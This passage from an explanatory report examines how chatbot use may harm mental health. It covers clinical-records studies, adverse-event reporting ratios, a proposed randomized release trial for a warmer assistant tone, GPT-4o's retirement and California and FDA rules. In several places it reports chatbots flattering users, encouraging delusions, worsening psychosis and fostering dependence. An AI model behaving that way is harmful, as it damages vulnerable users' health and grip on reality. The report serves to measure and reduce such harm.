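Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and they are probably more likely to record a chatbot that features in a delusion than one that eased someone's loneliness, so these numbers don't show that harm to mental health was slightly more common than benefit. Mentions of chatbots became more frequent during the study. In an article in Healthcare in Europe, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in recorded harm to greater awareness among staff, and expects that many more cases went unrecorded.

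Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

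| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Dates of notes | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Harms included | Any psychiatric symptom | Psychosis only |
| Patients with delusions or psychosis that chatbot use may have worsened | 11 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.020% | 0.013% |
| Helpful use | Counted | No separate category |

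The two shares are similar, but both depend on staff asking about the chatbot and writing down the answer. Bergson and colleagues say their Vanderbilt figure agrees with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison doesn't support either figure, because the two counts measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs in a single week, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues counted patients over more than three years, and only those whose notes linked their symptoms to a chatbot.

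In the Vanderbilt records, chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis in 28 patients. Of these, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions about a patient's recent life during a first episode, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

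Twenty-five of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medication, and the team judged that chatbot use had brought on new symptoms in a healthy person in only three cases. A safeguard limited to users with a known psychotic disorder would therefore miss many first episodes. Extending it to everyone with a psychiatric history would cover most of these patients, but also a very large number of people who may be at no special risk.

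Records could support stronger conclusions if clinicians asked every patient about chatbots. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, there are hardly any estimates of how many people in clinical populations use them for mental health, so researchers can't calculate the share of such users who come to harm. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes asking what patients use, why they use it, how attached they are, whether there are any risks or loss of touch with reality, and how it affects daily life. With consistent answers, researchers could compare users with non-users, or check whether users got worse after a particular update. They would still have to account for the possibility that people who are becoming ill use chatbots more.

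### What research on chatbot harms has not measured

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on how chatbots might damage mental health, many of which examine what chatbots write. Of 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented patients or standard questions. Like other tests with simulated users, these show that chatbots sometimes reply badly in a crisis, but they don't measure how real users fare. The reviewers found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms.

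Research on chatbot dependence studies users but rarely establishes cause. Of 36 articles, 19 reported correlations from a single point in time, one followed people over time and one was an experiment. Researchers often adapted questionnaires from work on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody had checked the questionnaire results against clinical assessments. One study found light to moderate dependence in 76% of users, but without such a check, that figure could include many people who use a chatbot often and enjoy it.

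The evidence on psychosis was the thinnest. Six of the seven articles were theoretical and the other tested chatbots with simulated users, so none studied patients' records. The review deliberately excluded research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good for any group.

### How drug regulators look for signals

Drug regulators also have to detect rare harms that trials were too small to find. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems used in the United States, including the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. Doctors, patients and companies send in spontaneous reports, which describe suspected reactions but don't come from tracking a defined group of patients. Regulators don't know how many cases go unreported, so they can't calculate a rate of harm from the reports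 alone.

Instead, they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

For the drug in question, a is the number of reports of the reaction and b is the number of all other reports. For the comparison drugs, c and d are the corresponding numbers. A ratio well above 1 is called a disproportionate signal and gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

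The same calculation would work for versions of an assistant. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Other versions | 40 | 1,560 | 1,600 |

Delusions make up 10% of reports about the new version and 2.5% of reports about the others, so the ratio is 4. This doesn't mean the new version makes delusions four times as likely. If news coverage prompted another 30 people to report delusions they blamed on the new version, the ratio would rise to 7.3 with no change in harm. If instead the new version had a fault that prompted 900 complaints about lost files, delusions would fall to 2.5% of its reports and the ratio to 1, hiding the signal.

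If every version encouraged delusions equally, a comparison between versions would give a ratio of 1. To detect a harm that all assistants share, a scheme would also need reports about other products, such as games or social media.

### A reporting scheme for chatbots

Of the existing collections of reports, the Human Line Project's form is the closest to spontaneous reporting, but it covers only harm, so it can't supply the ordinary complaints needed for the ratio. The version for families includes a question about the platform but no separate one about the model version, and most of the 185 accounts gave no usable date from which to work it out.

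The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies accounts of AI harm as incidents or hazards. Its entry on the Danish records study, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), attributes worsening illness and suicides directly to chatbot use, although the Danish team had warned that its notes were not evidence of a causal effect. A scheme that stored such summaries in place of the original details would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

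According to a 2025 article in Psychiatric Times, there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Nearly a year later, Morrin and colleagues wrote that no surveillance data were available for the severe effects they studied and called on researchers to collect reports as harms occur.

A useful scheme would have to record the exact model version, which users rarely know and developers can change overnight. The developer could attach it automatically, along with the amount of recent use and settings such as memory. Families and clinicians would need a way to report without access to the user's account, and the scheme would have to match their reports with the user's own to avoid counting one person twice. Reports should also include age, past illness and living situation, so that analysts could calculate the ratio separately for groups such as teenagers or people who live alone.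 If developers supplied the number of users in each group, analysts could also calculate reports per million users.

Such a scheme would be best at detecting sudden, recognisable events like a hospital admission. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop even when no reply is overtly unsafe. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends may have no event to report and no reason to blame the chatbot. Detecting these harms would require regularly asking the same people about their sleep and social lives, whether or not anyone had complained.

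## Designing a release test that can detect subgroup harm

A developer can ask people about their sleep and friendships before it releases a change. Suppose a new version of its assistant has a warmer tone. Users in an A/B test like it, and paired-profile tests with simulated users have revealed no obvious danger. The developer wants to know whether the tone harms isolated adults, adults with depression, or adults who have had psychosis or mania. It could find out with a trial that borrows methods from research on medicines, psychotherapy and school programmes.

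### Recruitment and consent

Under the decision rule described below, the trial needs about 4,720 people from each at-risk group. If each group made up 2% of users, a random sample would need 236,000 people to include that many. The developer can instead oversample, recruiting more people from a group than its share of users would provide, for example by advertising through clinics, patient charities and the app itself. Three groups would require about 14,000 people, and another 4,720 ordinary users would show how much the change helps everyone else.

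The consent form says that the two versions differ in tone, that the new one may be worse for some people, and that participants won't know which one they have. They can return to the old version at any time. The developer promises not to use their answers for advertising or training, asks permission to contact them if they stop using the assistant, and requests the name of a friend or relative who could say how they are doing.

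People in an acute crisis may be unable to give valid consent, so the trial leaves them out. A good result therefore wouldn't show that the new tone is safe for them.

### Baseline measures and follow-up

Before assigning participants, researchers ask them all about depression, loneliness, sleep, time spent with other people, unusual beliefs and past diagnoses. They then group participants by their answers and randomly assign half of each group to the new version and half to the old one. The developer keeps the old version unchanged for the control group throughout the trial, even if it updates the product for everyone else. If the developer suspects that the old version is already harmful, it could add a third arm with a more neutral tone, which would require recruiting 50% more people.

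The researchers repeat the questions after 4, 12 and 26 weeks. Interviewers who don't know which version a participant has can ask about the most serious symptoms. Self-reports may still mislead if a warmer assistant makes people more willing to admit distress. *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) says researchers don't yet know whether worse scores in school programmes reflect worse health or a change in how pupils report it. In the release test, sleep trackers and relatives' accounts would help to distinguish worse health from a change in reporting.

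Participants who stop using the assistant stay in the analysis. Staff phone them, offer a shorter questionnaire and pay them the same as everyone else. The meta-analysis *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* shows how missing participants could hide harm. In one of its trials, nobody in either group who completed the study had become significantly more depressed. But four people in the treated group were missing, and if all four had got worse, the rate would have been 11% in that group and zero among the controls.

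### How other trials define and record harm

*Do no harm* (Foulkes and Stringaris, 2023) describes a trial of mindfulness lessons in secondary schools. The lessons had no overall effect on depressive symptoms, but among pupils who started with more mental health symptoms, those who took the lessons became slightly more depressed than those who had their usual teaching. Foulkes and Stringaris want all such studies to report how many participants deteriorate and to have a plan for helping them.

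*Scoping review* (Guzman‐Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025) defines "potential harm" as any negative outcome that could plausibly be linked to a programme. This definition helps in deciding what to record but doesn't establish cause. *Annual Research Review* separates paradoxical effects, where a programme worsens the problem it was meant to solve, from externalities, which are harms to other outcomes or other people. A warm assistant that made lonely users lonelier would have a paradoxical effect. If a user neglected their children to talk to it, that would be an externality, which the developer would probably miss without asking the family.

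The protocol for *Clinical- and Cost Effectiveness of a Guided Internet-Based Intervention for Children*, a trial for teenagers whose parents have mental disorders, includes several ways to detect harm. Participants can report adverse events to coaches or researchers, who also measure worsening symptoms and ask about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The teenagers also complete a short form of the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) examine in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*.

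In the 32-item version, participants report whether each unwanted effect occurred, how much it affected them and whether the treatment caused it (*Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia Comorbid With Chronic Pain*). The effects include dependency and hopelessness, both relevant to chatbots. But a user whose delusion the assistant has encouraged is unlikely to blame the assistant. The developer should therefore compare how often each effect occurs with the two versions of the assistant, regardless of what participants think caused it.

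### The reliable change index

Questionnaire scores vary a little even when a person's health doesn't. Psychotherapy researchers often use the reliable change index to judge whether someone's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain:

RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD·√2·√(1 − r)).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's scores before and after, SD is the standard deviation of scores at the start, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it had no measurement error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change at the 95% level. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility* attributes this threshold to Jacobson and Truax.

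Suppose a depression questionnaire has an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84. The denominator of the reliable change index is 6 × 1.414 × 0.4, or about 3.4 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 6.7. With whole-number scores, a person must worsen by at least 7 points to count as reliably worse.

The threshold depends on who is in the study. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy does not meaningfully reduce depression in most people with epilepsy* gives thresholds of 6.49 and 3.34 points for the same depression questionnaire in two trials, because scores varied more in one trial than the other. A person who worsened by 5 points would have counted as deteriorating in only one of them. The developer should therefore fix one threshold in advance and use it for both versions.

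Other definitions of deterioration can classify the same person differently. Some trials count a 30% rise in a person's score as deterioration. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a rise from 10 to 13 meets that definition, but a rise from 40 to 47 does not. One small trial used a reliable change threshold of 6.09 points for the same questionnaire, which would count the second rise but not the first.

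### Why deterioration needs a control group

Reliable deterioration shows that a score has changed but not why. Even if nobody's health changed, measurement error would make about 2.5% of people (59 out of 2,360) appear to deteriorate.

About 5 to 10% of people in treatment for depression and anxiety deteriorate, according to *In the Absence of Effects*, but the odds of deteriorating are lower in treatment than on a waiting list. Someone who saw only the treated patients could mistake a protective treatment for a harmful one. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a pilot trial, one participant in the treated group and one in the control group reliably deteriorated on the depression measure. The researchers counted missing participants as unchanged, including six of the 26 people in the treated group, so the numbers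 could have been higher.

The index can also miss a modest harm that affects many people. If the warmer tone raised everyone's depression score by 2 points, few people would cross the 7-point threshold. The developer should therefore also compare average scores. With 2,360 people per arm and an SD of 6, it could estimate the difference to within about a third of a point.

### A decision rule for each at-risk group

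Before the trial begins, the developer sets a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept. Suppose 10% of each at-risk group reliably deteriorate within 12 weeks on the old version, and the margin is 3 percentage points. The developer releases the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below 3 points in every group. The table shows invented results.

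| Group | Old version | New version | Increase in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10.0% | 9.2% | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.9) | Pass |
| Isolation | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | Pass |
| Past psychosis or mania | 10.0% | 11.6% | 1.6 (−0.2 to 3.4) | Fail |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant harm in any group, and the developer might release the new version. Under this rule, the developer can't release it, because an increase of more than 3 points remains plausible among people who have had psychosis or mania. The rule also removes the advantage of running a small trial. With only 100 people per arm, the interval would extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate, so even a harmless version would almost certainly fail.

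The number of people needed in each arm of each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.476)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 2,360.

With the figure 1.476, a harmless version has a 93% chance of passing in each group, and so about an 80% chance of passing in all three. If the developer planned for the usual 80% chance in each group, a harmless version would fail in at least one group about half the time. The developer doesn't need to correct for testing several groups, because the new version has to pass every test.

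The margin is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one. In a group of 10 million users, an increase of 3 percentage points means that 300,000 more people deteriorate. A margin of 1 point would require nine times as many participants, about 21,000 per arm in each group. Even then, the rule would limit only the net harm to each group.

Missing answers can change the release decision. Suppose 10% of isolated participants don't respond, and nonrespondents with the new version deteriorate twice as often as respondents with it. The estimated increase would rise by about 1 percentage point, which would put the top of the interval above the margin. The developer should decide in advance which assumptions about missing answers the new version must still pass under.

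Passing the test wouldn't rule out harm that develops more slowly. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee thought monitoring of mental health devices after release should mirror the evidence gathered beforehand. An assistant's developer could do this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a year and continuing to ask both groups the same questions.

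### Independent monitoring and early stopping

Medical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who can see the results for each arm during the trial. The board for this trial could include psychiatrists, statisticians and people who have lived with psychosis or depression. It would need the power to stop the trial without the company's agreement, and its members' pay shouldn't depend on the result.

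The board would examine each at-risk group separately and adjust for repeated checks. If the versions are equally safe, testing for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

The board could therefore require stronger evidence, such as a difference of 2.5 standard errors. Suppose 590 people per arm in one group had reached 12 weeks, and 15% had deteriorated with the new version compared with 10% with the old one. The difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, so the board would return that group to the old version. It can be cautious because abandoning a change of tone matters far less than abandoning a promising cancer drug.

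The board would review any suicide attempt immediately, and a clinician would call anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or showed reliable deterioration, without waiting for statistical results. These calls protect participants but may make the new version look safer than it is, because ordinary users won't get them. Counting each participant's first deterioration, before anyone intervenes, would reduce this problem.

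### Privacy and the risk to volunteers

Many people would object to a company inferring that they are lonely or mentally ill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that detecting suicidal thoughts may require companies to analyse conversations and keep sensitive mental health data. The trial avoids most of this problem by asking volunteers about themselves. The objection is much stronger against a product that continually assesses every user.

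The best justification for giving at-risk people a version that the developer suspects could harm them is that an untested release would expose far more of them, without their consent and without a clinician to call if they got worse. This justifies the trial only if the developer doesn't know whether the change is harmful and would otherwise consider releasing it. If simulated conversations already show the new version encouraging delusions, the developer should fix or abandon it. The developer could also begin the trial with a few hundred people at lower risk and expand it only if they stay well.

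### When protecting a few costs many

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the change raised the total welfare of 980 people by 98 points and lowered that of the other 20 by 40 points. Cancelling the change to protect the 20 would leave users as a whole worse off.

Researchers disagree in a similar way about school programmes. Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023), in *RE*, accept that such programmes may harm some pupils, but point out that most young people with mental illness get no treatment and that lessons for everyone can reach them. *Avoiding erroneous decisions* disputes the broader case for ending these programmes. Foulkes and Stringaris argue that even a harmless programme has a drawback if it takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

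The argument from lost benefits is strong when the alternative is no help, but weaker for a change of tone, because users keep a working assistant while the developer looks for a safer version. A developer that still wants to accept the harm can set a wider margin, but has to do so openly and before seeing the results.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Some users value behaviour that a developer wants to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after protests. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February; by then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users had told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI pointed them to newer models with adjustable warmth and enthusiasm.

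Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that the 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. Some tried to recreate GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially ostracised or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also warned that losing it could cause some people to grieve as if they had lost a friend.

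These protests don't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted to keep it, since people can become attached to something that harms them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish that retiring the model was good for them either, because it reports usage and preferences but no welfare outcomes. Withdrawing a model could also harm a subgroup, and a developer could test for this in the same way. It could ask for volunteers among the model's users, randomly assign half to lose access three months before the others, and compare how the two groups fare.

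Even if the model on average harmed the people who loved it, there would be a case for letting informed adults keep using it. That case is weakest for someone whose illness prevents them from recognising the harm.

### Changing the tone for everyone or only for flagged users

A developer that finds harm in one group could withhold the new tone only from users an automated system flags as at risk. Suppose the system flags 80% of the 20 vulnerable users in the earlier example and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The table compares this policy with three others, including a milder tone that gives the 980 half the benefit and doesn't affect the 20.

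| Policy | Vulnerable users harmed | Total change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| New tone for everyone | 20 | +58 |
| New tone except for flagged users | 4 | +85 |
| Milder tone for everyone | 0 | +49 |
| Old tone for everyone | 0 | 0 |

Flagging gives the highest total, but it misses four vulnerable users and wrongly withholds the new tone from 49 who are not vulnerable. Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged users are vulnerable. The privacy objection is also strongest here, because the developer would have to keep analysing everyone's conversations to keep the flags up to date. The milder tone needs no such surveillance and harms nobody, but gives up 36 points of benefit. A milder tone that kept most of the benefit would be the better choice. Either policy is a new version of the product and would need its own test.

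### What developers have promised and what the law requires

After the April 2025 launch, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over bad assistant behaviour, but that commitment does not include measuring how vulnerable users fare.

California has two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also send the state annual reports, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts and bars any personal information from the reports. Excluding personal information protects users, but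 it means nobody could use the reports to find out what later happened to a particular person.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the other law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. If an operator doesn't determine users' ages, it must apply the child protections to everyone.

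SB 1119 doesn't require the kind of trial described here. An operator can rely entirely on public benchmarks if it explains why. A June draft would have made operators consider children's known vulnerabilities, differences between age groups and data from actual use, but the final text has no such list. It defines psychological harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", which might exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer. It is also unclear whether making an assistant's tone warmer would count as a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that "materially changes" functionality or performance.

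Independent compliance audits must begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Operators can't make an auditor's pay depend on the findings. California passed separate laws on independent evaluators and a registry of AI auditors, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat a condition, so a general-purpose assistant usually falls outside its review. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical chatbot for treating depression. The committee wanted trials with participants who resembled real patients, doubted that waiting-list control groups were suitable, and called for large, well-controlled trials in children. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*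 (2025) records the chair's statement that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). The paper creates no new duties. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). As of 20 November, it had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.
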